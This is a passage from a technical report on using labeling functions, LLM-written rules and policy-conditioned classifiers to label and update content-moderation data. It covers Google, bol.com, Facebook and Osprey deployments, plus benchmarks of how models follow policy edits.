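| Yelp reviews | $3.87 | 84.5 | $0.005 | 57.5 |

The programs also did better on the other three tasks, by 2 to 8 points. They did best where a few words nearly decide the label, as in sorting documents by whether they are about colon, lung or thyroid cancer. They did worst on reviews, where people often express an opinion without using an obvious word for it. Explicit threats are probably more like the cancer documents, and veiled threats and irony more like the reviews.

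The programs cost about four cents for all eight tasks, compared with about $26 for direct labels. That is hundreds of times less, though the amount saved is small.

Using a better model to write the programs helps. With programs by GPT-4, the score on Yelp reviews rose from 57 to 82, nearly as high as with GPT-3.5's direct labels. Giving the model more information about the task helped only sometimes. Adding a description of the dataset and its labels raised the accuracy of GPT-4's programs on financial news from 49% to 63%, but lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5's programs on YouTube comments from 92% to 64%. Adding a policy clause to the prompt may therefore not produce a better rule, so the team has to test the result.

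*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a review that keyword rules miss. A Yelp reviewer reported that a business no longer opened to the public, although its website and storefront still listed opening hours. No rule from Alchemist or a similar system, DataSculpt, voted on the review. One Alchemist rule looked for phrases such as "terrible" and "rude staff", and the review contained none of them.

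Their own system, EXPONA, adds two other kinds of labeling function to the LLM's keyword rules: small classifiers trained on word frequencies, and classifiers trained on a language model's representation of the text. Both learn from a small set of gold labels, usually 1.5% to 3% of the data, and abstain when they aren't confident. EXPONA had the best or joint-best score on all 11 datasets, but its median gain over a small neural network trained on the gold labels alone was only about 2 points. EXPONA also loses some of the benefit of writing rules, because people can't read a trained classifier line by line.

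Two of EXPONA's findings are useful even for a team that keeps only readable rules. Letting rules abstain raised the final F1 on YouTube comments from 78 to 87. More rules did not always help. On a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, label quality peaked at 20 rules of each kind and fell at 40, probably because the extra rules were redundant or noisy.

None of these studies tests generated rules on a content policy. The closest task they share is spam detection. Spam has a few recognizable forms and almost no exceptions, so good results on it are weak evidence that an LLM can write a usable rule for posts that quote abuse to report it.

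### Repairing rules

People can edit a faulty rule by hand. Li and colleagues' RuleCleaner system automates this using a few dozen gold labels, up to about 150. It treats each rule as a tree of yes-or-no conditions. First it finds the smallest set of votes to change so that enough rules vote on each labeled item, most of those votes are right, and each rule is right often enough. Then it produces those changes by adding conditions to the rules, using the words that best separate the items each rule got right from those it got wrong.

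For example, one rule votes "positive" on any product review that contains "star" or "stars". Two of the labeled reviews say "one star", so RuleCleaner adds a condition that changes the vote to "negative" if the review also contains "one". The repair is sensible but crude, because the rule now also votes "negative" on "one of the best, five stars".

GPT-4's rules needed many repairs. One rule voted "not spam" on any text message that contained "call", "message", "buy" or "help", among other words, although spam often uses "call" and "message". Repairing GPT-4's rules improved the labels on eight of nine datasets.

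The repairs also made the choice of label model almost irrelevant. Before the repairs, average accuracy ranged from 54% for MeTaL to 69% for majority vote. Afterward, all four methods tested were between 67% and 69%, with majority vote gaining only half a point. This fits the earlier evidence that the quality of the rules matters more than the method of combining them.

The repaired rules are harder to read, though. With 40 gold labels, the average rule for text-message spam grew into a tree 11 levels deep with about 25 nodes. Each added condition comes from the words in a small sample, not from the policy. If the sample's allowed posts about senators all happened to mention the budget, a repair might make "budget" a condition for allowing an insult. Someone on the policy team should approve each new condition, and if a rule needs ten of them, it may be better to replace it with a narrow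 question.

The gold-labeled items in these tests were split evenly between those the label model had labeled correctly and those it had labeled incorrectly. To build such a sample, a team has to draw from a larger gold-labeled set, so it needs more gold labels than the number used in each repair.

### Combining people, rules and LLMs

Two systems from 2026 combine these uses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DALL*, let people define rules by filling in a form instead of writing code. A rule consists of named groups of phrases and the labels that they lead to. In a simplified version of this format, the harassment policy's clauses H1 and H3 might look like this:

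```
insult    = "pathetic idiot", "moron"
reporting = "he wrote", "she called me"

insult                  ->  VIOLATING
reporting, then insult  ->  ALLOWED
```

When two rules match, the longer one wins, so the exception overrides the prohibition without any estimate of the rules' accuracy. The format can't express every kind of precedence. If two rules are equally long, the newer one wins, so the order in which people wrote them could decide whether a post violates the policy.

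DALL then selects for review the posts on which the rules conflict, every rule abstains, or a trained classifier has low confidence. An LLM suggests labels for these posts with reasons, along with new phrases and rules, and a person decides what to accept. In a study with 36 participants, DALL was at least as accurate as the labeling tools it was compared with and took much less time. All the participants had a background in computer science and the texts were restaurant reviews and tweets, so the study doesn't show whether policy staff could use DALL to encode exceptions.

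*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) uses LLMs to find errors in benchmarks for writing database queries. Four LLMs each write a query for the same question. Labeling functions then check whether the benchmark's answer returns the same results as these queries, whether it has the same structure, and whether it fits the wording of the question. The system doesn't ask the LLMs themselves whether the answer is right. A label model combines the labeling functions' votes, and the system then learns which LLM to trust for which kind of query.

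On 298 tasks that people had checked, SALUS had an F1 of 0.919 for finding errors, compared with 0.890 for a majority vote of the four LLMs. Removing any one of the three types of evidence lowered F1, by up to 0.044. Votes based on different types of evidence had an average correlation of 0.08. That figure isn't directly comparable with the error correlations among LLM judges, but it suggests that a team gains more by checking different things than by asking several models the same question.

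SALUS gives the example of four LLMs that are each right 65% of the time, where the chance of all four agreeing on a wrong answer is at most 1.5%. It states that this assumes the models' errors are independent, which is often not true of LLMs. Moderation decisions are also harder to check than queries, because a program can run a query and compare the results but has no similar test for whether a post was a threat.

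### Is a rule that calls an LLM still inspectable?

A reader of `quotes_abuse` can see that it applies only to posts with quotation marks, what question it sends to the LLM, which answer produces a vote, and which policy clause it implements. The team can also store the LLM's answer for every post, but nobody can see how the LLM got from the post to that answer.

Reading the question isn't enough to know what the rule does, as the "check out" example shows. The labels also depend on settings that don't appear in the question. Smith and colleagues adjusted T0++'s answers to offset its bias toward particular words, which raised F1 on married couples from 45 to 63 but lowered accuracy on YouTube spam from 95% to 92%.

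However, a narrow question is easier to test than a verdict on the whole policy. A reviewer who doesn't know the rest of the policy can still read 100 posts and decide whether each writer is quoting someone to complain about them. The LLM's rate of agreement with the reviewer gives the team a useful estimate of the rule's accuracy. If they agree on only 60 posts, the team knows which question to rewrite, whereas a wrong verdict on the whole policy could come from any clause.

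A provider may also update or retire the LLM, after which the same question could produce different votes on the same posts. The team needs to record the exact model and settings with each answer, and rerun the test when either changes. The team can avoid surprise updates by running an open model itself.

If every rule calls the same LLM, the rules may also make the same mistakes. An LLM that doesn't recognize a new slur could miss it both when asked about insults and when asked about attacks on protected groups. Adding rules based on word patterns and account data reduces that risk.

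Code written by an LLM has none of these hidden steps once it is running, but someone still has to read it.

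## Two industrial deployments: Google and bol.com

Google and the Dutch online shop bol.com have both tried labeling functions on their own content and published the results. Google's developers wrote rules to find a topic, a product category and a type of event, but the company doesn't name any of the three. At bol.com, professional moderators turned parts of the shop's policy on prohibited products into rules. Google employed most of its study's authors, and several others had helped create Snorkel. Bol.com employed one of its study's authors. Neither company published its rules or data, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

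### Ten rules for a topic

A Google team that already ran more than 100 classifiers needed another to find content on a particular topic. A keyword filter selected 684,000 unlabeled items, and one developer wrote ten labeling functions for them. Some checked the web address an item linked to, some used the names an existing model had found in the text, and some used a topic model to rule items out. Snorkel DryBell, Google's version of Snorkel for very large datasets, combined the functions' outputs into labels for training a logistic regression classifier.

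To see how much hand labeling this replaced, Bach and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on larger and larger hand-labeled sets. The hand-labeled version needed about 80,000 labels to match the classifier trained on the rules' votes. With 175,000, it scored 4.6 points of F1 higher.

Writing the rules also took hand labels. The developer could consult a development set of 11,000 labeled items, which the team also used to tune the classifier, so the saving was closer to 69,000 labels. The test set also had 11,000 items, but only about 95 of them (0.86%) were positive. The measured recall could therefore be off by up to ten points, and a gap of 4.6 points of F1 could partly be due to chance.

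Google published only relative scores. In the table, 100% is the F1 of a classifier trained directly on the hand-labeled development set. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that classifier catches half of the relevant content or nearly all of it.

| What produced the predictions | Topic | Product category |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the development set | 100% | 100% |
| Rules' combined votes, with no classifier | 93.9% | 102.7% |
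| Classifier trained on the rules' votes | 117.5% | 105.2% |
| Same, but with equal weight for every rule | 109.0% | 103.2% |
| Same, but with pattern rules only | 86.1% | 62.5% |

Training a classifier improved on the rules by 25% for the topic and 2% for the products. For the topic, the rules alone did worse than a classifier trained on the 11,000 labels.

Weighting the rules by their estimated accuracy also improved results, by 7.7% and 1.9%. Label models did better here than in the benchmark where majority vote beat them. Google's label model was simple and assumed that the rules erred independently and that half of all items were positive.

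The 109.0% doesn't fit the other published figures. With equal weights, precision was 54% of the baseline and recall was 164%, which gives an F1 of about 91% of the baseline. If those two figures are right, weighting raised F1 on the topic by about 30%, not 7.7%.

### Slow signals, fast classifiers

Some of Google's rules could not have run in production. A classifier that checks content as it arrives has little time for each item, so it can't depend on a web crawl or a slow language model. Other useful signals, such as monthly statistics about a source, don't exist yet at that moment, and some are too private to use in a live system. Bach and colleagues call all of these signals "non-servable".

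Labeling functions can use such signals because the functions run offline, on stored items. The classifier trains on the resulting labels, but its only inputs are the fast ones, such as the words in the item. It learns to predict from these what the slow signals would have shown.

Suppose a labeling function for harassment votes "violating" if five recipients block the sender within a day of a message. Those blocks haven't happened yet when the message arrives, but a developer can run the function on last month's messages and train a classifier to predict the resulting labels from the text. If messages that lead to blocks often mention the recipient's home, the classifier can flag a new message that does so as soon as it arrives.

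When Bach and colleagues removed every rule that depended on these signals, leaving only pattern-based rules, F1 fell below that of a classifier trained on the development set (last row of the table). Recall rose, but precision fell by about half on the topic task and by more than 60% on the product task. Developers who have only keywords can therefore expect much worse results than Google's headline figures.

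A classifier also can't recover information that its inputs don't contain. "See you at home tonight" may be a threat from a stalker or an ordinary message from a husband. If only private data about the relationship distinguishes the two, the classifier is trained on the same text with both labels and learns a probability in between.

*Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) describes a system that uses rules to label training data and also feeds the fastest ones to the trained model as inputs, provided they don't depend on later events.

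### A wider product category

Google's product case is the closest of the three to a policy change. The team already had a classifier that detected references to a category of products, and the company decided to widen the category to include many accessories and parts. If the category had been cameras, tripods would now count.

Any item labeled "not in the category" might mention an accessory, so the team had to relabel or discard all the old negatives. Including the old positives slightly lowered F1, even though their labels should have remained correct because a camera still belongs in the wider category. This was probably because the old positives contained cameras but no tripods, which pulled the classifier toward the old definition.

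One developer wrote eight labeling functions for the new definition and ran them on 6.5 million items. Some of the functions used keywords to separate accessories in the category from unrelated accessories. The resulting classifier matched one trained on 12,000 hand labels and came within 5.1 F1 points of one trained on 50,000.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the development set contained 14,000 hand-labeled items, more than the number of hand labels the rules replaced. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The classifier trained on those 14,000 labels did worse than the one trained on the rules' votes, yet 12,000 hand labels were enough to match the rule-trained classifier. The two sets of hand labels may have come from different samples, or the difference may be noise, since the test set had only about 190 positive items.

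The old classifier was trained on hand labels, so there were no rules to edit. The case shows how quickly hand labels can lose their value when a definition changes, but it doesn't test whether existing rules are easy to update.

### Combining 140 signals

In the third project, Google wanted to detect certain events on two of its platforms as they happened. It already had 140 sources, including small models, heuristics and relationship graphs, that could identify the events later. Developers turned each source into a labeling function and used the combined votes to train a neural network whose inputs were limited to information available in real time.

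The network found 58% more events of interest than the same network trained on a simpler combination of the sources. Quality also rose by 4.5% on an internal metric that Google doesn't describe. But the simpler combination labeled an event positive whenever any one of the 140 sources did, so a few bad sources can mislabel many events. The result doesn't show that the label model would beat majority vote or hand labels.

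The engineers also used the estimated accuracies to find poor sources that nobody had noticed, which they then repaired or removed. For a team with hundreds of old rules, this might be as useful as the labels.

### Rules mined from old labels

A later Google project used a program instead of people to write the rules. In *Leveraging Organizational Resources to Adapt Models to New Data Modalities*, Suri, Chanda and colleagues (2020) describe a team that had 18 to 26 million hand-labeled text items for each of five tasks and needed classifiers for images. They give hate speech, explicit content and illegal products as examples of what such classifiers detect.

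Google's internal services describe text and images in the same terms, such as topic. The program searched the labeled text for features much more common in positive items than in negative ones, or the reverse, and turned each feature into a labeling function for images. Another function labeled images by their similarity to labeled text.

On the one task where the team compared them, these automatic functions scored 2.7 F1 points higher than rules written by experts. The experts spent seven hours over two weeks writing theirs, while the program took under four hours. A classifier trained only on hand-labeled images needed between 4,000 and 750,000 of them, depending on the task, to outperform the final classifiers, which also learned from the labeled text.

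Mining works when the definition stays the same and only the format changes. The program can't write a rule for a policy clause that no annotator has applied, and the rules it does write aren't linked to clause numbers. Suri and colleagues also warn that unless a person checks them, such rules may pick up features unrelated to the task. Even with automatic rules, launching a classifier usually took weeks because the team still needed a representative, hand-labeled test set.

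### Moderators write the rules at bol.com

The bol.com study is a more direct test of encoding a policy. The shop excludes products that are illegal, cause harm when people make or use them, don't match customers' expectations, fall outside what the platform can handle, or express hate or discrimination. It divides these groups into specific categories, each with its own classifier. Winkler, Brugman and colleagues chose six of these categories for *Exploring Inspiration Sets in a Data Programming Pipeline for Product Moderation* (2021).

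One moderator per category had 60 minutes to write rules from experience, without labeled examples. Most rules matched keywords in product descriptions, and the researchers translated them into code. The moderator then had 30 minutes to revise the initial rules after seeing up to 100 products. Each moderator did this separately with three samples: products on which every rule had abstained, products on which rules conflicted, and products on which a trained classifier had been most wrong.

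The scores below are F2, which gives more weight to recall than F1 does, because missing a prohibited product matters more to bol.com than a false alarm. The last column gives the score for flagging every product, calculated from the makeup of each test set.

| Category | Initial rules | Violating products in test set | F2, initial rules | After seeing abstentions | After seeing conflicts | After seeing classifier errors | Flagging everything |
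|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 14 | 113 of 760 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Single-use plastic | 13 | 250 of 931 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Smoking and drugs | 15 | 21 of 342 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Magnetic balls | 5 | 10 of 688 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Weapon-grade knives | 5 | 28 of 421 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Illegal wildlife | 6 | 20 of 627 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

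Winkler and colleagues' conclusion that moderators can get quite far on experience alone holds for fur, but in three of the six categories the initial rules scored a lower F2 than flagging every product would. Flagging everything would be useless in practice and is a weak baseline, even though F2 favors it.

Half an hour with real products sometimes improved the labels a lot. For magnetic balls, which are dangerous because children can swallow them, the score rose from 0.08 to as much as 0.65. But the test set had only ten such products, so finding one or two more could account for most of the difference between the three revised versions. For fur, where the rules were already good, every revision made the labels slightly worse.

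The moderator who wrote the rules for knives had only basic experience with that category. Winkler's thesis on the same project, *Snorkeling for Beginners* (2020), reports that the trained classifiers' performance reflected how well each moderator knew the category. Writing rules still seems to require expertise, even if it may replace thousands of labels.

The scores in the table are for the label model's output, not for the final classifiers, which may have done better. Training the final classifier raised F1 by 25% in one of Google's cases but only 2% in the other, so its effect here is hard to guess.

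### Why the labels were poor

In most categories, between 31% and 56% of the training products received no votes. Most of the remaining products received a vote from only one rule, so the label model had few votes to compare. The researchers also kept Snorkel's default settings, which treat violating and allowed products as equally common, although violating products made up only 1.5% (magnetic balls) to 27% (single-use plastic) of the test sets. Some of the low scores may therefore be due to the label model rather than the moderators' rules.

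A few rules cast most of the votes. After one revision, a single rule for allowed products voted on 69% of the plastic items, while three of the other 14 rules never voted. The moderators tried hard not to miss prohibited products, which may be why most rules had low precision.

The moderators also deleted only one rule in the whole study. After the first revision for magnetic balls, a rule that the moderator had left unchanged was lowering F2 by 21%, though the researchers measured this on a sample with only seven violating products. Winkler and colleagues suggest that moderators may have trusted their original choices or overlooked deletion, as people often do when they try to improve something. A rule set that people only add to will become harder to read and accumulate more duplicates.

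Winkler and colleagues compare the 90 minutes each moderator spent on rules with a week or more of labeling by hand. They do not count the time needed to turn the rules into code and to label the test products. Even so, 90 minutes is attractive when a platform has to react to something new, such as the fake cures Amazon removed in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The bol.com moderators lacked the large development sets and internal models that Google's developers had. Since Google's pattern rules also did badly without other signals, the weak results at bol.com may be due more to the limits of keywords than to the moderators. A shop could add rules based on images or a seller's past violations, with engineers writing the rules from moderators' descriptions.

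### Facebook trains on its enforcement rules

Some later safety systems also learn from rules, but without a label model. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook detects accounts that are fake, hijacked or used for spam or scams. The system learns from more than 30 million automatic labels for abusive accounts. Over half come from existing enforcement rules, such as those that catch users who send friend requests too quickly or share links to known phishing sites. The rest come from user reports and the signatures of known attacks.

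When reviewers checked a sample of the automatic labels, 90% to 95% were correct. Facebook uses these labels to train a neural network on all four types of abuse at once. It then trains a second model on 240,000 human labels, using the patterns the network learned.

The human labels seem to have helped a lot. In a test on accounts that had already passed earlier checks, a network trained only on automatic labels caught 22% of the abusive accounts at 95% precision, while the two-stage system caught 50%. Facebook estimates that the two-stage system reduced the share of abusive accounts in production from 5.2% to 3.8%.

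The engineers also kept the classifier from copying the rules too closely. An experimental spam model had learned to flag almost everyone who posted a link, because spammers post so many. The deployed system therefore ignores an account's own features and uses only its connections, such as friends, groups and devices, which are also harder for an attacker to change.

Combining label sources without modeling their conflicts can leave contradictory labels in the training data. Mercado Libre, a Latin American online marketplace, trains a classifier for forbidden products on labels from user reports, manual reviews, text patterns and fixed rules. *Improving Data Quality with Training Dynamics of Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (2022) gives the example of two nearly identical listings for a hearing aid, one labeled forbidden and the other allowed.

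Other companies now get labels from LLMs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that gives an LLM the content and an expert-reviewed policy description. The LLM's F1 was within about 0.5% of human reviewers'. The company uses these labels to estimate how common violations are, rather than to train a classifier, and regularly tests the LLM against new expert labels.

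### Rules that decide cases directly

Rules engines don't use a classifier. In *Osprey*, Miller and Ayu describe the engine that Discord built to act on events such as logins and messages. When a rule matches, Osprey can attach a label such as "spammer" to an account or reject the action. This label is a record on the account rather than a training example.

In December 2025, Discord's version handled about 400 million actions a day with 2,288 rules, and an average action triggered about 500 of them. New rules take effect without a software release. Developers can also write functions that bring in outside information, such as a machine-learning model's link-spam score.

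Osprey doesn't estimate how accurate the rules are. In Miller and Ayu's example, the engine acts if any rule on a list matches, the same logic as the crude baseline in Google's event project. One bad rule can therefore penalize an innocent user even if every other rule indicates no violation. Rule writers can reduce this risk by requiring several conditions to hold at once.

Bluesky uses Osprey too. ROOST (2026), the nonprofit that maintains Osprey, reports that the software processes over 45 million events a day there and takes more than 100,000 enforcement actions. One rule, about 20 lines long, labels an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a listed high-risk country and uses a web domain known for T-shirt spam. Safety analysts used to ask an engineer to change the code, but can now write such rules themselves. They produce 22 rules a month, up from 13. ROOST gives no error rate,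 so it is unclear whether the additional rules have made enforcement more accurate.

Direct rules suit spam and fraud, where attackers leave recognizable traces and responses must be fast. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* recommends using Osprey to "automate the obvious and investigate the ambiguous", which leaves people or other models to handle cases such as veiled threats.

The two approaches can share the same rules. Osprey stores the result of every evaluation, and a table of which rules matched which events is very close to a label matrix. Discord and Bluesky use these records to investigate abuse. A team that added examples of permitted behavior could also train a classifier on these records, as Facebook does with its enforcement rules.

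## Updating the labels when the policy changes

A stored table of votes is most useful when the policy changes, because a team can edit one rule and recompute every old label. If people made the labels, someone has to find the posts that the change affects and read them again. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) says that relabeling old data after a guideline revision is often impractical. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, says that relabeling has historically taken weeks or even months.

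### Policy change and content drift

A policy change alters the correct labels of existing posts. If the harassment policy starts to allow insults in satire, a comedy account's old post calling someone an idiot goes from violating to allowed. Content drift, which affects the label matrix differently, changes what new posts look like but not the correct labels of old ones.

| What happens | Correct labels of old posts | Label matrix before anyone edits a rule |
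|---|---|---|
| The policy gains an exception for satire | Some change | No change |
| People invent a new insult | No change | Coverage falls on new posts |
| People put insults in quotation marks to keep them up | No change | `insult_words` and `quotes_abuse` conflict more often on new posts |
| Gamers start calling their friends "idiot" | No change | Little or no change |

The rules' votes stay the same after a clause changes, so the team can't use any statistic based on those votes to detect that the labels are out of date. The team has to learn of the change from the policy's owners. Once a developer edits a rule, votes on old posts change only in the columns of the edited rules.

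Falling coverage is only a hint of drift. If the coverage of `insult_words` drops from 4% to 3%, people may be using new insults or just insulting each other less. Reading some of the posts on which every rule abstained usually shows which. The gamers' greeting is harder to notice, because the rule votes as often as before but is wrong more often. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) therefore lets a rule's accuracy change over time with the mix of posts.

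A policy change can also cause drift. Once satire is exempt, some users will label their insults as satire.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the platform lets users attach a satire label to a post, and the policy gains a sixth clause, H6, which allows insults in posts with that label. H6 is an exception to H1 (insults) but not to H2 (threats). `insult_words` votes on 4,000 of the 100,000 posts in the archive, and 300 of those 4,000 have the satire label.

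The developer first searches for rules that cite H1 and finds only `insult_words`. The update edits that rule and adds another:

```
insult_words      H1, H6
    if item.satire_label
        return ABSTAIN
    (the rest is unchanged)

labeled_satire    H6
    if item.satire_label
       and a word from INSULTS is within 5 words of "you" or a @username
        return ALLOWED
    return ABSTAIN
```

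The edit removes the votes that are now wrong, and the new rule supplies training examples of the exception.

Next, the developer reruns all the rules on the archive and compares the new votes with the old ones. Rerunning code on 100,000 posts takes very little compute. Rules that query an LLM can reuse their stored answers if the question hasn't changed, which also prevents a newer version of the LLM from changing unrelated votes.

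The comparison produces a list of posts whose label changed. With an accuracy of 0.6 for `insult_words` and an assumed 0.9 for `labeled_satire`, the probability that the microwave post violates the policy falls from 0.6 to 0.1, as intended. But the list also includes a post labeled as satire that reads "I'll kill you, you idiot". Its probability falls from 0.86 to 0.31, although H2 still prohibits threats. The developer makes `labeled_satire` abstain whenever a threat rule votes, and the probability rises to 0.8. Someone reading either rule on its own could easily miss this mistake.

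Reviewers then check the changes. They could read all 300 posts in a few hours, but they would need to sample a longer list. If they found 4 errors in a random sample of 100, the true error rate would probably be between 2% and 10%.

The list can't show posts that should have changed but didn't, such as those from accounts that put the satire label on their profile instead of on each post. The team can find these with a method from *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. After a policy revision, the researchers search the archive for posts similar in meaning to a few examples and run a separate keyword search. Moderators then review the results.

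The team retrains the classifier only after these checks. The classifier takes the satire label as an input because the exemption depends on that label rather than the text.

Finally, the team revises its gold labels, because a test set labeled under the old policy would count correct decisions about satire as errors. The team needs to review only the gold posts that H6 might affect. A random test set of 2,000 posts would contain about six insults labeled as satire, too few to measure how well the classifier handles the exception. The team should add perhaps 100 more and report the results on them separately. It should also check that previously correct decisions are still correct after the update, as LEDGER does when it repairs a rule.

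If H5 lowers the threshold for a public figure from a million followers to 500,000, the developer only has to change one number. Widening a prohibition is harder, as Google found with its product category, because existing rules may not detect the newly prohibited items.

### Refitting changes other labels

The example above kept the label model's old accuracy estimates. Refitting the model after editing a rule can change labels that have nothing to do with satire.

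The three rules from the triplet calculation vote on every post and have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts are satirical insults. Rule 1 used to vote "violating" on all 200, and its edited version votes "allowed". The other two rules are unchanged. Rule 2 votes "violating" on 160 of the 200 and rule 3 on 100.

Rule 1 now agrees with rule 2 on 120 fewer posts, while it agrees with rule 3 exactly as often as before. Refitting gives these results:

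| | Before the edit | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between rules 1 and 2 | 62% | 60.8% |
| Estimated accuracy of rule 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Estimated accuracy of rule 2 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Estimated accuracy of rule 3 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Probability of a violation when rules 1 and 2 vote "violating" and rule 3 votes "allowed" | 0.51 | 0.41 |

After refitting, rule 3 narrowly outvotes rules 1 and 2 when they disagree with it, whereas before it narrowly lost. They disagree with it on 11% of posts, so refitting flips the more probable label on about 1,000 posts that aren't satire, which is five times the number of posts the edit concerned.

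The new labels are about as accurate as the old ones, since the probabilities for these posts were already close to 0.5. If the classifier trains on probabilities, the shift from 0.51 to 0.41 may not matter much. But a team that rounds its labels would have about 1,000 changes that don't correspond to any policy decision, which would make the intended changes hard to find in the list.

Part of the refit is justified. Under the new policy, rule 2's accuracy falls from 70% to 68.8% because most of its votes on satire are now wrong. But its accuracy on all other posts is unchanged, so its old weight is still right for them. Rule 3's higher estimate is an error, since its true accuracy is still 90%.

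The simplest safeguard is to freeze the old accuracies and use the reviewers' labels to estimate only the new rule's accuracy. A post's label can then change only if at least one of its votes changed, so the edit could affect at most 200 posts here. The team can refit the model later if drift requires it, and review the resulting changes separately.

A second safeguard is to review every changed label, starting with posts that the edited clause doesn't cover. If the weights are frozen, almost none of those posts' labels should change, so each one that does probably points to a bug. Majority vote has no weights to refit, which is another reason to consider it besides its good benchmark results.

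Retraining the classifier can also change unrelated decisions. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which small differences in training, such as a different random seed, changed moderation models' decisions. The team should therefore compare the old and new classifiers on ordinary posts as well as satire.

### Editing the text instead

A team can update a policy-conditioned classifier just by editing the policy text, with no archive to relabel and no model to retrain.

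In *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023), OpenAI claimed that using GPT-4 to label content cut the cycle of policy changes "from months to hours". Policy experts label a small set of examples, GPT-4 labels the same examples from the written policy without seeing the experts' answers, and the experts examine the disagreements and clarify the text. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the policy. For large volumes, OpenAI suggested training a smaller model on GPT-4's labels. Unlike GPT-4, that model has to be retrained after each policy change unless it also takes the policy as input.

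Five months later, Willner, who had led OpenAI's trust and safety team, and Chakrabarti were more cautious in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024). They called the method "quite brittle", said that models tended to "lose the plot" in long instructions, and considered general-purpose LLMs too slow and expensive for live moderation. They recommended writing policies specifically for the model, usually with the allowed content first.

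Their later model, CoPE, addresses the speed and cost. It has 9 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Given a policy and a text, it outputs a single token, 0 or 1, in under 200 milliseconds.

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on contradictory examples so that it would label posts according to the policy text instead of general ideas about harmful content. For each type of harm, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or more permissive versions. For some types, they also made small variations, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. The same post could therefore violate one policy but not another, so a model that didn't use the policy text could not label the post correctly under both.

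This works only if each policy gives clear answers. The researchers refined each draft with a method they call binocular labeling. They had an LLM reword the draft without changing its meaning, then used a GPT-4-based tool to label posts under both wordings. They examined the posts that got different labels, clarified the draft and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

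CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o on every reported test. The scores are F1 out of 100.

| Type of content | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS, an outside dataset) | 84 | 84 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 |

GPT-4o is now an old model, so the comparison is little evidence of how CoPE would do against current ones. The test policies were new to CoPE, but most were variations on policies it had trained on. CoPE was weakest on harassment, the subject of the toy policy, where almost a third of the posts it flagged were allowed. The researchers also left out criteria that depend on an author's intentions, so the results don't show whether CoPE could apply an exception for people who quote abuse to report it.

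Other developers now train on similar contrasts. *SingGuard* (2026) describes editing rules, such as by adding exemptions, and recomputing the correct label for the same content. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this for records of AI agents' actions. Its 4-billion-parameter model was right on 89% of the paper's own test cases and 72% of DynaBench, an outside benchmark. DynaGuard, an older model of the same size from DynaBench's developers, scored 67% on AdaGuard's test cases and 74% on DynaBench. Each model beat the other on its own developers' benchmark, so a platform should test a model on the platform's own policy before relying on it.

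### Do the models follow the edit?

Deleting a labeling function always removes its votes, but a model given a written policy may not change its verdict when a rule is deleted. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this directly in *LPG* by taking unsafe conversations and removing only the rules those conversations violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. The 8-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard, a model trained specifically to apply user-written policies, did so in only 36%. Its accuracy also fell from 82% to 74% on average when the researchers reordered the rules without changing them.

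*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested policy edits that change the verdict on an image. For example, one policy allows nudity in medical images and another prohibits it everywhere. The benchmark has 265 images, 28 policies and 2,000 image-policy combinations. Its Policy Shift Score takes pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image and counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both right. A model that never changes its answer scores 0, and random guessing would score about 25.

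| Model | Accuracy | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 72.1 |

PolicyShiftGuard-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training, including on matched pairs like those in the test. This training improved the model greatly, but it still fails more than a quarter of the pairs. On the half of the benchmark whose policies were not in its training data, it had a higher Policy Shift Score than Gemini (70 against 56), but Gemini was more accurate overall (78% against 70%).

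*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle exceptions, which are harder. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots with its own three policies. The first policy has about 16 separate rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The third has a similar structure but uses invented concepts that no model could know from training. The model must list every violated rule, and the table shows how often its list was exactly right.

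| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

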